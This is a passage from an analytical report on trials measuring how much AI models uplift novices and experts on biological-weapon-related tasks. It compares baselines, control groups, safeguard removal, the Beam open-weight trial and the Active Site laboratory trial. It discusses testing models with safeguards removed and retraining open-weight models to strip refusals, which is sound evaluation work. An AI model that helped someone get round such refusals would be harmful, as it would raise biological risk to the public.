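| OpenAI, experts | 50 with PhDs | Up to 5 hours | GPT-4 that did not refuse | +0.88 on a ten-point scale, not significant |
| OpenAI, students | 50 with at least one biology course | Up to 5 hours | Ordinary GPT-4 | +0.25 on a ten-point scale, not significant |
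| Mouton, Lucas and Guest | 36 in teams of mixed background | Up to 80 hours each | Two models with safeguards | No significant difference |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Several models from 2025 | Accuracy up from about 5% to 17% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 PhD-level biologists | 4 days | Safeguards removed | 1.97 times the mean score |
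| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 18 PhD-level biologists, besides the Opus 4.6 group | 16 hours over 3 days | Safeguards removed | Significantly better protocols |

Which group gained more from AI can depend on how the gain is measured. Novices in the 2025 trial more than tripled their accuracy, while the biologists with Opus 4.5 doubled their score. In percentage points, though, the novices gained about 12 and the biologists about 33. The scores also measure different things, since the novices' score is the share of questions they answered correctly and the biologists' is the share of marks they earned for a long document. If Anthropic had counted only protocols without critical failures as successes, the measured uplift from Mythos Preview would have been zero, because nobody in either group produced such a protocol.

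The Virology Capabilities Test allows a somewhat fairer comparison, because novices, experts and models have all taken it. Novices gained 22.6 percentage points from LLMs. Experts scored 22.2% without LLMs, so they would have to score 44.8% with them to gain as much. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.9% alone, according to Anthropic. Experts who submitted its answers unchanged would gain about 21 points, while novices who did the same would gain about 38.

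When a model does a task better than its users, experts can gain more from it than novices only if they improve on its answers in ways novices can't, such as by noticing its mistakes or asking better questions.

There is some evidence that specialists can do this. In another test of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and graders judged none of the plans to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. More specialised experts red-teamed the same model and consistently arrived at largely feasible scenarios. But Anthropic assumes that such experts could work out credible plans without AI, so the quality of their plans does not show how much the model added. The experts typically rated its help at 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields.

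Several of these experts independently concluded that the model helped most on subjects the user knew least about. That would favour novices, but one expert warned that the model may only seem more helpful there because people can't recognise its errors outside their own field. The novices in the 2025 trial were overconfident, which fits this warning. A novice can gain a great deal on average and still not know which parts of a plan are wrong, and one critical failure is enough to ruin it.

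On written questions, novices probably gain more than experts, because they start much lower and can get most of the benefit by copying the AI's answers. There is less evidence on complete plans. People with specialised knowledge produce better plans with AI than general biologists do, but no trial has measured how much of that difference is due to AI. The only direct comparison, by OpenAI, suggests that experts gain more, but OpenAI gave the experts a more cooperative model.

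### The difficulty of an expert baseline

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on a laboratory trial, argues that experts deserve more attention because AI will bring them to dangerous levels of ability first. Studies of experts are hard to run well because "expert" covers people who know very different things. Someone with a PhD in one branch of biology may be close to a novice in another.

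Even specialists can score poorly on the questions used to define expert performance. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own sub-areas. A novice who beats that score with AI has done better than the average specialist on unusually hard problems under a short time limit, but this doesn't show that the novice could take over the specialist's work.

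Other baselines define experts more broadly. On the UK AI Security Institute's own questions, experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. These experts had relevant PhDs or equivalent professional experience, which could mean four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that career may know a lot about biological threats but not have done lab work for years, so they could be a poor substitute for a working virologist on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

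The meaning of "non-expert" also varies. In a trial of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had five three-person teams develop catastrophic scenarios. It calls them "non-expert teams" in one place, but elsewhere says they combined expertise in the subject, in language models and in operations. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, but all their plans had critical gaps. Readers who took "non-expert" to mean people with no training could badly misjudge what the result implies about novices.

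Differences between experts matter most in small trials. Suppose that six controls each score 0.3 and the AI group averages 0.6, for a ratio of 2. If one of the controls has worked on a closely related problem and scores 0.9 instead, the control group's mean rises to 0.4 and the ratio falls to 1.5, even though the AI is as helpful as before. With six people in a group, random assignment cannot ensure that rare knowledge is spread evenly between the groups.

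Recruiting more experts would help, but there are few to recruit, and security requirements reduce the number further. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. Its experts had to work under supervision at a secure site without their phones. OpenAI also kept the sample small on purpose, because each additional participant would spend hours learning about biological threats.

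A crossover design solves part of the problem. Every participant does some tasks with AI and others without, so an unusually good virologist raises the scores in both conditions. The ten non-scientists in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* worked this way. However, the method needs several tasks of similar difficulty, and researchers must vary which ones each person does with AI. It also suits short questions better than long plans, because people who have spent 16 hours on one protocol with AI may use what they learned when they work on the next one without AI.

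## What the control group may use and how the AI group is equipped

Most of the biology trials compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. Researchers can instead give the control group an older or rival AI model, or try to recreate the tools people had a few years ago. The same model can show large uplift compared with one of these control groups and little compared with another.

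In 2025, Anthropic tested how much two of its models helped people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Gupta and colleagues, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, which had only the internet, and those using Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 1.70 times as high. If the control group had used Sonnet 4, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been about 1.5.

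### The internet, public models or the past

Comparing AI with the internet alone shows whether AI helps at all. The comparison works only if the control group doesn't use AI, which is getting harder to ensure as search engines build it in and more websites publish AI-written text. McCaslin and colleagues, who interviewed people with experience of running uplift studies, suggest blocking some search engines or websites and giving participants devices that researchers can monitor. They also recommend paying bonuses for good work, because attackers are likely to be highly motivated and a control group that doesn't try will make AI look more useful than it is. But bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat. Suppose that 5% of participants would succeed without AI and 20% with it. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI, 8% of that group will succeed, and the measured gain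 will be 12 percentage points instead of 15.

Blocking AI also puts the control group in a position that few attackers are in today, since almost anyone can use a chatbot. To find out what a new release adds, researchers can give the controls the best tools that are already public, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Among public models, a closed one with strong safeguards may help an attacker much less than a weaker one without safeguards, so researchers have to choose carefully. Their choice also goes out of date quickly, because open-weight models catch up with closed ones in a few months, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

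A third option is to compare AI with a fixed point in the past, which shows how far the risk has risen since then. Anthropic, for example, has limited its control groups to "2023 level online resources". Nobody can fully recreate the web of 2023, though, and participants have changed as well. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most uplift studies to recruit college students who already know something about AI. Some will have learned science from chatbots and will keep that knowledge when researchers take the chatbot away.

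Researchers could instead compare new results with those of an old study. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that AI systems change too fast for any single study to serve as a lasting baseline for them. Results from people without AI should stay useful for longer. Luca Righetti helped run the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. In a February 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, he argues that the trial established what novices can do, which had been a major point of disagreement. Later researchers can use that result if they keep the tasks, time and type of participant the same.

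### What safety frameworks compare AI with

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many capability thresholds refer to improving what people can do but don't specify whether those people already have AI. The same increase in risk can be minimal or substantial, depending on what the model is compared with. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to compare models with "appropriate base cases" before deciding which it is.

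Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This fixed baseline predates ChatGPT, so everything chatbots have added since counts towards the threshold. A trial can approximate the baseline by giving its control group today's internet with AI blocked. OpenAI was still using the framework in 2026, when it applied it to its Astra models.

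Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later date for its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Those included GPT-4, so any help GPT-4 could give does not count towards the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no date.

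Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, compares its models with what is already public. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a "Limited" risk rating means a model does not materially expand the threats people face "relative to comparable open-weight models".

### The Beam trial

In that report, Reflection AI describes a human trial of Beam, its first open-weight model. The trial tested whether Beam would help a novice attacker more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An outside firm recruited people who had not studied science or technology and had at most an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with the models given aliases so that participants didn't know which one they had. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus in a laboratory, using only their assigned model. The trial did not include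 a group that used only the internet.

An expert marked each plan against 14 pass-or-fail indicators, some weighted more heavily than others. The indicators made up 80% of the score, and the rest depended on how far the plan progressed through the necessary stages.

The mean score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but only three of the 20 participants scored above zero, two of the ten with Kimi K3 and one of the ten with Beam. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score, and without that person the group's mean would have been about 1.1. The difference between the models was not statistically significant. With only three nonzero scores, one group was bound to have at least two of them even if the models were equally helpful.

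Reflection AI saw slight evidence that Beam was the safer of the two models. But because the sample was small and one score was far from the rest, it said it could conclude only that neither model offers novice attackers "material bio uplift". The trial could not measure uplift, however, because it had no internet-only group. The conclusion has some support, since most participants scored zero and controls could not have scored lower, so neither model can have raised those participants' scores. Still, ten people per group are too few to rule out a substantial effect. When one person in ten scores above zero, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from under 1% to about 45%. The task may also have been too hard for novices to finish in five hours without the internet, whichever model they had.

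The gap between the models, if real, may come more from refusals than from knowledge. On text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3 50.5%. But Beam refused 64.6% of the requests in a benchmark of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Reflection AI describes the version of Beam in the human trial only as a pre-launch checkpoint, so refusals may have held its users back. Refusals are a weaker protection in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because people who download the model can retrain it.

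### The moving baseline

If developers compare each release only with the models before it, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no study reports. McCaslin and colleagues describe a "ratcheting" effect, in which better and better comparison models obscure how capable a new model is in absolute terms. In this invented example, 5% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, and each new model adds 3 percentage points.

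| What novices use | Novices who succeed | Gain over the previous row | Gain over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 5% | – | – |
| First model | 8% | +3 | +3 |
| Second model | 11% | +3 | +6 |
| Third model | 14% | +3 | +9 |
| Fourth model | 17% | +3 | +12 |
| Fifth model | 20% | +3 | +15 |

Suppose every developer has promised to add safeguards if its model gives novices a gain of 10 points. None of them will ever have to add safeguards if they all compare each new model with the previous one, but the fourth model will reach the threshold if they compare it with the internet alone.

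Small steps are also much harder to detect. A trial would need about 2,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 17% to 20%, but just over 70 per group for the same chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 20%. A series of trials with 100 people per group could easily find no significant uplift at any step, even though the success rate had quadrupled over the whole series.

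Reflection AI's benchmark results show how a comparison with public models can hide a high level of ability. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. All 13 open models the company compared scored between 48.3% and 61%, so every one did better than most experts. Beam came first by only 0.3 percentage points, so it adds almost nothing compared with the other open models. These scores do not mean that a novice could use any of the models to do laboratory work. But if the existing models were already dangerous, a new one that merely matched them could still receive a "Limited" rating.

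A developer can reply that it controls only its own release. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another will do little to stop them. Anthropic similarly argues that overall risk depends on many developers, and that if the careful ones paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. Its policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

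OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker protection. OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

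The developer's reply is a good argument about a single release, but it doesn't address whether the total risk is acceptable. Each release also affects later decisions. Now that Beam is public, the next developer can use it as a comparison, just as Reflection AI used Kimi K3. This matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot take them back if a later study finds a problem.

Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by making both comparisons. Under its framework, OpenAI measures capability against the tools of 2021 and considers rivals' releases only when deciding what safeguards it needs. Reflection AI could have added a group with only the internet to its trial. Righetti says that most of the cost of a trial is fixed, and that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. The laboratory trial he worked on cost $1.9 million.

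### Safeguards, tools and extra models

Results also depend on whether the AI group's model has safeguards. A trial with safeguards on measures how much help people can get from the public product, while a trial with them removed measures how much the model could help if they failed. McCaslin and colleagues warn that publishing only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Refusals have affected both cyber and biology trials.

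Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 trial in which Anthropic gave some experts the ordinary version of Claude 3 and others a "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests. With random assignment, this design can separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of the model. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial couldn't separate them because all the experts had one version and all the students had the other. Anthropic's trial found no significant uplift, but with only 30 participants across three groups, it could have detected only a very large effect.

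OpenAI now tries to measure the most an attacker could get from a model. It tests a version that hardly ever refuses, with the highest settings and the best available supporting software. If it plans to release the model's weights, it may also train the model further, as an attacker could. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models.

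Participants may also do better with several models than with one. Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that people can ask one model to check another's work, and that some models are better at particular tasks or easier to use. The novices in the 2025 trial of computer-based biology tasks had several models, which is realistic, since attackers can switch between models too. But a developer can't learn the effect of its own model from a trial like that. If two models together are more useful than either alone, a new model can add risk even when it is no better than those already public.

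Measured uplift also depends on the tools the AI can use. A chatbot gives advice that the user has to carry out, while an agent can run software, look at the results and try again. In a benchmark of DNA design, Beam worked as an agent with programming tools and succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts. Nearly all the novices who used Beam scored zero, though on a much broader task. A trial in which people only chat with a model may be weak evidence of what they could do with an agent, especially if most of the work can be done on a computer.

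Agents can also make repeated attempts. On another biology task, Beam's average score was 27.9%, but the best of its three attempts at each problem averaged 51.6%. An attacker who can recognise the best attempt would benefit from that difference. Novices often can't tell which attempt is best, so the extra attempts may help experts more.

The design of the interface can change the result. People use an AI tool more if it is easy and pleasant to use, so a trial with a clumsy interface may find little uplift from a model that could have helped participants. McCaslin and colleagues advise researchers to test any interface they build before the study starts. They also suggest that participants doing laboratory work might benefit from a tool that sends live video of the workbench to the model.

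### Training people to use AI

Practitioners interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues reported that the AI group's results depend heavily on how well its members use AI. Some participants didn't know they could upload pictures of an experiment, or that a more detailed request could get a better answer. AI groups often used the models less than researchers expected. Other participants relied so heavily on AI that they forgot they could search the internet.

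Some researchers therefore train participants before the study starts. Most interviewees thought participants should be trained, or already know the tools, when a study is meant to measure the most a model can do. But if only the AI group is trained, its members may also learn some biology from the trainer, and the measured uplift will include that knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving both groups the same training in AI, even though the control group will not use it.

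Righetti argues that trials may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, because they measure the model and its users' skill together. Many participants may be slow to learn to use AI well, and 40% of those in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image. Other people may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so its participants had little time to master any one of them.

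The average result can hide a few very successful users. Suppose 10% of the AI group are practised users and half of them succeed, while 8% of the others do. About 12% of the whole group will succeed. If 5% of the control group succeeds, the measured gain will be 7 percentage points, although the practised users' success rate was 45 points higher than the control group's. A determined attacker with months to practise might be more like these users than like the average participant.

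However, the practised users might have done better than average even without AI, because people who are good with chatbots may be good at research in general. Researchers can't tell by comparing them with the rest of the AI group, because practice wasn't randomly assigned. They could find out more by training a random half of each group to use chatbots and checking whether training increases the gain from AI. That would take a much larger trial, and a few hours of training still wouldn't replace months of practice.

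Righetti says researchers don't yet know whether trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect, and that it will take more data to show whether uploading images helps. He also thinks the laboratory trial is good evidence that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmark results.

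## Laboratory studies in which the facilities are provided

Much of the case for worrying about AI and biology is based on written tests, on which models were doing very well by early 2025. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as Righetti notes in his post for METR. It was unclear whether such a model could help a novice do the physical work. In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site tested this in the largest laboratory trial of AI uplift so far. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

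### The Active Site trial

Active Site recruited 153 laboratory novices around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, above the population average of 100.

Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone took four hours of training in how to use AI before the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The control group could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Four people in the control group later admitted using AI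 once or occasionally, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The middle three were the "core" tasks, because anyone making a virus from scratch would have to do all of them. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, so participants had to find a method, work out how to use the machines, and choose materials from an inventory that included things they did not need. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

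Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five controls (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

| Task | Controls who succeeded | AI group who succeeded | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
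| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of controls succeeded (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session over the eight weeks, the gap was slightly larger (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant, but these people were not a random sample of those who started. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing several tasks, and they used a one-sided test, which makes it easier to find a benefit.

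Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. They ran this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Still, the interval's upper limit makes it look unlikely that AI helps novices as much in the laboratory as on computer-based tasks, where LLMs more than tripled their accuracy.

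The AI group also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. This is weaker evidence of AI's help than it seems, because the steps in each task follow one another. If more people in one group start a task, that group will probably still be ahead several steps later, even if AI has stopped helping by then.

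### A lower starting success rate than expected

Before the trial's results were known, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the group as 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Most of the group overestimated how well the novices would do.

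| Prediction for all three core tasks | Controls | AI group | Difference in percentage points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.1 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate. They also expected the smallest risk ratio, so they seem to have overestimated novices more than they overestimated AI. There were only 17 virologists, so these differences between groups of forecasters could easily be noise.

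The planners' error is easier to trace because they assumed a success rate for each task. They expected 53% of controls to succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at DNA assembly and 42% at virus production. The cell culture figure was almost exactly right, although Hong and colleagues describe success at that task as much higher than anticipated. The other two figures were far too high. The planners also expected AI to help most with DNA assembly, raising success to 85.5%, but that was the only task on which the AI group did worse than the controls.

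These errors left the trial with much less statistical power than its planners intended. They had chosen about 75 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected, which was that about 14 controls and 31 people in the AI group would complete the core tasks. Only five controls and four people in the AI group did. Given the observed success rate of 6.6% without AI, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which corresponds to a success rate of about 12% in the AI group, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which corresponds to about 17%. The trial would therefore probably have missed a doubling of the success rate.

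Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus, but only four of them had also completed the other core tasks. Nine controls produced the virus, and five of them had completed the other tasks. If two more of the AI group's virus producers had completed the DNA assembly, the AI group would have finished slightly ahead.

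Five controls completed all three tasks. Multiplying the separate success rates together, as if the tasks were independent, would have predicted only about one. Success at the tasks was related partly because people had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production, and partly, no doubt, because some people were better at laboratory work.

The pass marks also affected the starting rate. So few people passed the first task that the researchers began letting participants move on with less accurate results on the second day. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, they also lowered the amount of virus required for a pass to a fifth of the original, because participants had received so little material. Stricter pass marks could only have made successes rarer and weakened the comparison further.

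### Prior experience and general ability

Some of the novices had a little more experience than others, so Hong and colleagues could test whether experience changed the effect of AI. They did this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. The odds ratio for AI fell by about a third with each standard deviation of extra experience. That would mean AI helped the least experienced people most, but the result was not significant (P = 0.27), and the confidence interval includes the opposite effect.

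The test was weak because the participants had such similar levels of experience. Active Site had excluded anyone with much experience, and 84% of those it accepted scored between 0 and 10 on a 30-point experience scale. The average score on the cell culture part of the scale was about half a point out of six. Prior experience did not predict who would succeed at cell culture, which suggests that the differences in experience were too small to matter. The results therefore cannot show how AI would affect a trained technician.

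People who had used language models less seemed to gain more from them, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Research on fluent users would suggest the opposite. The four hours of training may have narrowed the gap between regular users and everyone else.

Each additional standard deviation in non-verbal reasoning nearly doubled the odds of succeeding at cell culture, and the benefit was about the same with AI as without it. AI doesn't seem to have made up for lower ability here, although participants took the reasoning test at the end of the trial, so scores are missing for many of those who had dropped out. The average participant scored well above the population average, so less able people might do worse than these success rates imply, with or without AI.

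### Hands-on skill and wrong advice

The effect may be small because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that untrained people are often held back more by a lack of skill than by a lack of knowledge. Some of what participants in the Active Site trial reported fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show techniques that are hard to describe. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while controls became more convinced that it would have helped.

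The pattern of successes fits less well. Cell culture requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half the controls succeeded at it with only the internet. Most people in both groups failed at DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty is in choosing the right pieces and materials before the lab work starts. The models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although the AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the controls, it was no quicker to request the right ones.

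A later study of the participants' chats, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), supports this second explanation. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The newer generation of models gave more accurate advice. A 2026 model recommended the right pieces of DNA and the right method for joining them where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones.

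How well the result applies to current models depends on what held the novices back. If it was poor advice, similar novices should do better with the models of late 2026, but if it was a lack of manual skill, better advice will help much less. The forecasters mostly expected slow progress. When Parry and colleagues surveyed them again after revealing the results, the median forecast was that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. But they made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much the advice had improved, and AI's benchmark scores have outpaced most forecasters' short-term expectations before. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models.

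AI may also become better at teaching hands-on skill. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system from a team at Stanford and Princeton. A camera in the goggles watches the wearer's hands, and the display flashes a warning if they reach for the wrong tube. The developers hope to train new scientists to expert level quickly, but no controlled trial described here can support a claim that strong. When Romero-Severson and colleagues earlier tested a similar tool, a version of ChatGPT with video and sound, volunteers found it distracting, had trouble pointing the camera at their work and mostly went back to reading text.

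### What the laboratory supplied

The participants started with very little skill but with resources that few novices have. Hong and colleagues say that their results do not show whether participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project without more expertise or resources. Someone with no laboratory would therefore succeed less often than either group did. Whether the uplift would also be lower depends on how it is expressed and on what else AI can do.

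| What the trial supplied or left out | Effect on success rates, compared with someone who has no laboratory | Effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Pushes them up | Pushes the percentage-point difference up; pushes the risk ratio down if AI could help people obtain equipment |
| Stocked materials | Pushes them up | The same, but also hides the cost of buying the wrong things on AI's advice |
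| Acquiring materials and setting up, left out | Pushes them up | Pushes the difference up; the ratio could be too high or too low |
| Safety training | Probably pushes them up slightly | Probably pushes it down slightly, if AI could have taught some of the same things |
| Pay | Probably pushes them up | Unclear |
| Simplified, separate tasks | Pushes them up | Pushes the difference up; the effect on the ratio is unclear |

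Equipment is the simplest case. If only one novice in 20 could get access to a similar laboratory, and AI had no effect on who did, the gain of 13.5 percentage points in cell culture would shrink to about 0.7 points across all novices, but the risk ratio would still be 1.25. As in the earlier example of a project with several stages, the ratio changes only if AI makes a difference at the stage the study skipped, which here is getting access to a laboratory.

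The trial included part of the problem of obtaining materials. Participants had to work out what they needed, but they chose from a limited list of items that were all in stock. A wrong choice lost them time, whereas someone ordering their own supplies would also lose money and might not discover the mistake for weeks. AI that recommends the right materials would therefore help more outside the trial than inside it, and AI that recommends the wrong ones, as the mid-2025 models often did, would set users back further.

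No laboratory trial has measured how much AI helps people obtain or set up a laboratory. Anthropic's written trials asked participants to plan how someone might acquire a weapon, but not to carry out the plan. This missing measurement is probably the largest gap in the evidence on people with few resources. The measured risk ratio could be too low for them if AI helps them choose and install equipment, or too high if it misleads them with confident instructions for machines not covered in its training data.

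The effect of pay is also hard to assess. Participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. Somebody covering their own costs might give up sooner, but a committed attacker could be more persistent than an undergraduate with a summer job. Persistence might help the controls more, since they needed more attempts at cell culture, or it might help the AI group more by giving them time to recover from the AI's mistakes.

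The trial also simplified some of the work, especially the DNA assembly, and split it into tasks that participants could attempt separately. They did not have to use the product of one task in the next, so a flaw that would have ruined a real project might not have mattered. The laboratory analysed their DNA samples and returned the results within a day, which helped them see whether their work was going well. The virus was also simple to make. Someone attempting a harder project without this help would be less likely to succeed, with or without AI.

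Parry and colleagues' forecasters seem to have treated laboratory skill as one obstacle among several. They estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. When asked to imagine that a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without it, they raised their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold effect in the laboratory therefore roughly doubled the risk they forecast. These forecasts are only judgements, and they varied widely, but they illustrate why the trial's risk ratio is not an estimate of how much AI multiplies the risk of an attack.

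### Limits that a real actor would not face

The trial's time limits also made success less likely than it might be for someone acting on their own. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, spread over eight weeks, and couldn't stay late when an experiment needed attention or continue after the trial ended. More time would almost certainly raise success rates in both groups. It could increase the measured uplift, because the AI group had got further through most of the tasks and more of its members might have finished, or reduce it, if the controls were just slower and would have caught up. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to run for longer.

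Participants were not allowed to study the tasks at home and could use their assigned tools only during sessions. An attacker could spend every evening reading, watching videos or questioning a chatbot. The ban probably lowered success in both groups. It could have reduced the measured uplift, because an AI tutor might make home study more productive, or increased it, because months of ordinary study might teach the control group much of what the AI would have told them.

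The trial barred participants from getting outside help. They could read online forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked email and messaging apps. A knowledgeable friend could answer many of the questions that people put to AI, so allowing such help would probably have raised the control group's success rate more than the AI group's. The trial may therefore overstate uplift for an attacker who knows a willing biologist, though the restriction is realistic for someone working alone.

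The AI group could use several of the best general models of the time, but not specialised biology systems or tools built to guide someone through laboratory work. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. This limit makes the results understate the uplift for an actor with better tools, though it matters little for someone who would only use a chatbot.

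These restrictions lower the success rates, while the free laboratory raises them. Nobody has measured either effect, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out. The trial's success rates are probably too high for a novice with no laboratory and no money, because an extra month of study is of little use without somewhere to work. They are more likely to be too low for a novice who already has a laboratory and plenty of time.

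### Smaller laboratory studies

The Los Alamos pilot gave its ten novices even more than Active Site did, because an expert offered help whenever they got stuck. After the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it had finished. If ChatGPT had made no difference, its users would still have had a lead that large by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final chemical analysis found the expected product for three people with ChatGPT and two without it.

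The expert help probably made the two groups more alike, since it gave the control group some of the guidance that ChatGPT might have given. Some ChatGPT users also said that its long replies slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers should choose equipment to match a stated threat model. For example, a study of a lone attacker with little money should not rely on expensive software or powerful computers. They suggest defining uplift for such a person as the ability to complete a procedure with limited, imperfect supplies and no new equipment, but no published trial has yet done this.

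Anthropic ran a smaller trial in 2024. Eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for AI to improve on the controls' performance. Anthropic concluded that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many people had suggested. The Active Site trial, which Anthropic helped to fund through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, partly supports this. Many novices could learn to grow cells, but few could complete the harder tasks. Success at basic procedures is a poor predictor of success at a long sequence of difficult ones.

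The UK AI Security Institute reports a more positive finding from its internal studies, in which novices with access to an LLM could succeed at hard laboratory tasks and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The Institute gives no success rates and does not mention how people did without the model, so its report is evidence of what novices can do with AI but not of uplift. The missing comparison matters because five controls in the Active Site trial completed all three core tasks without AI.

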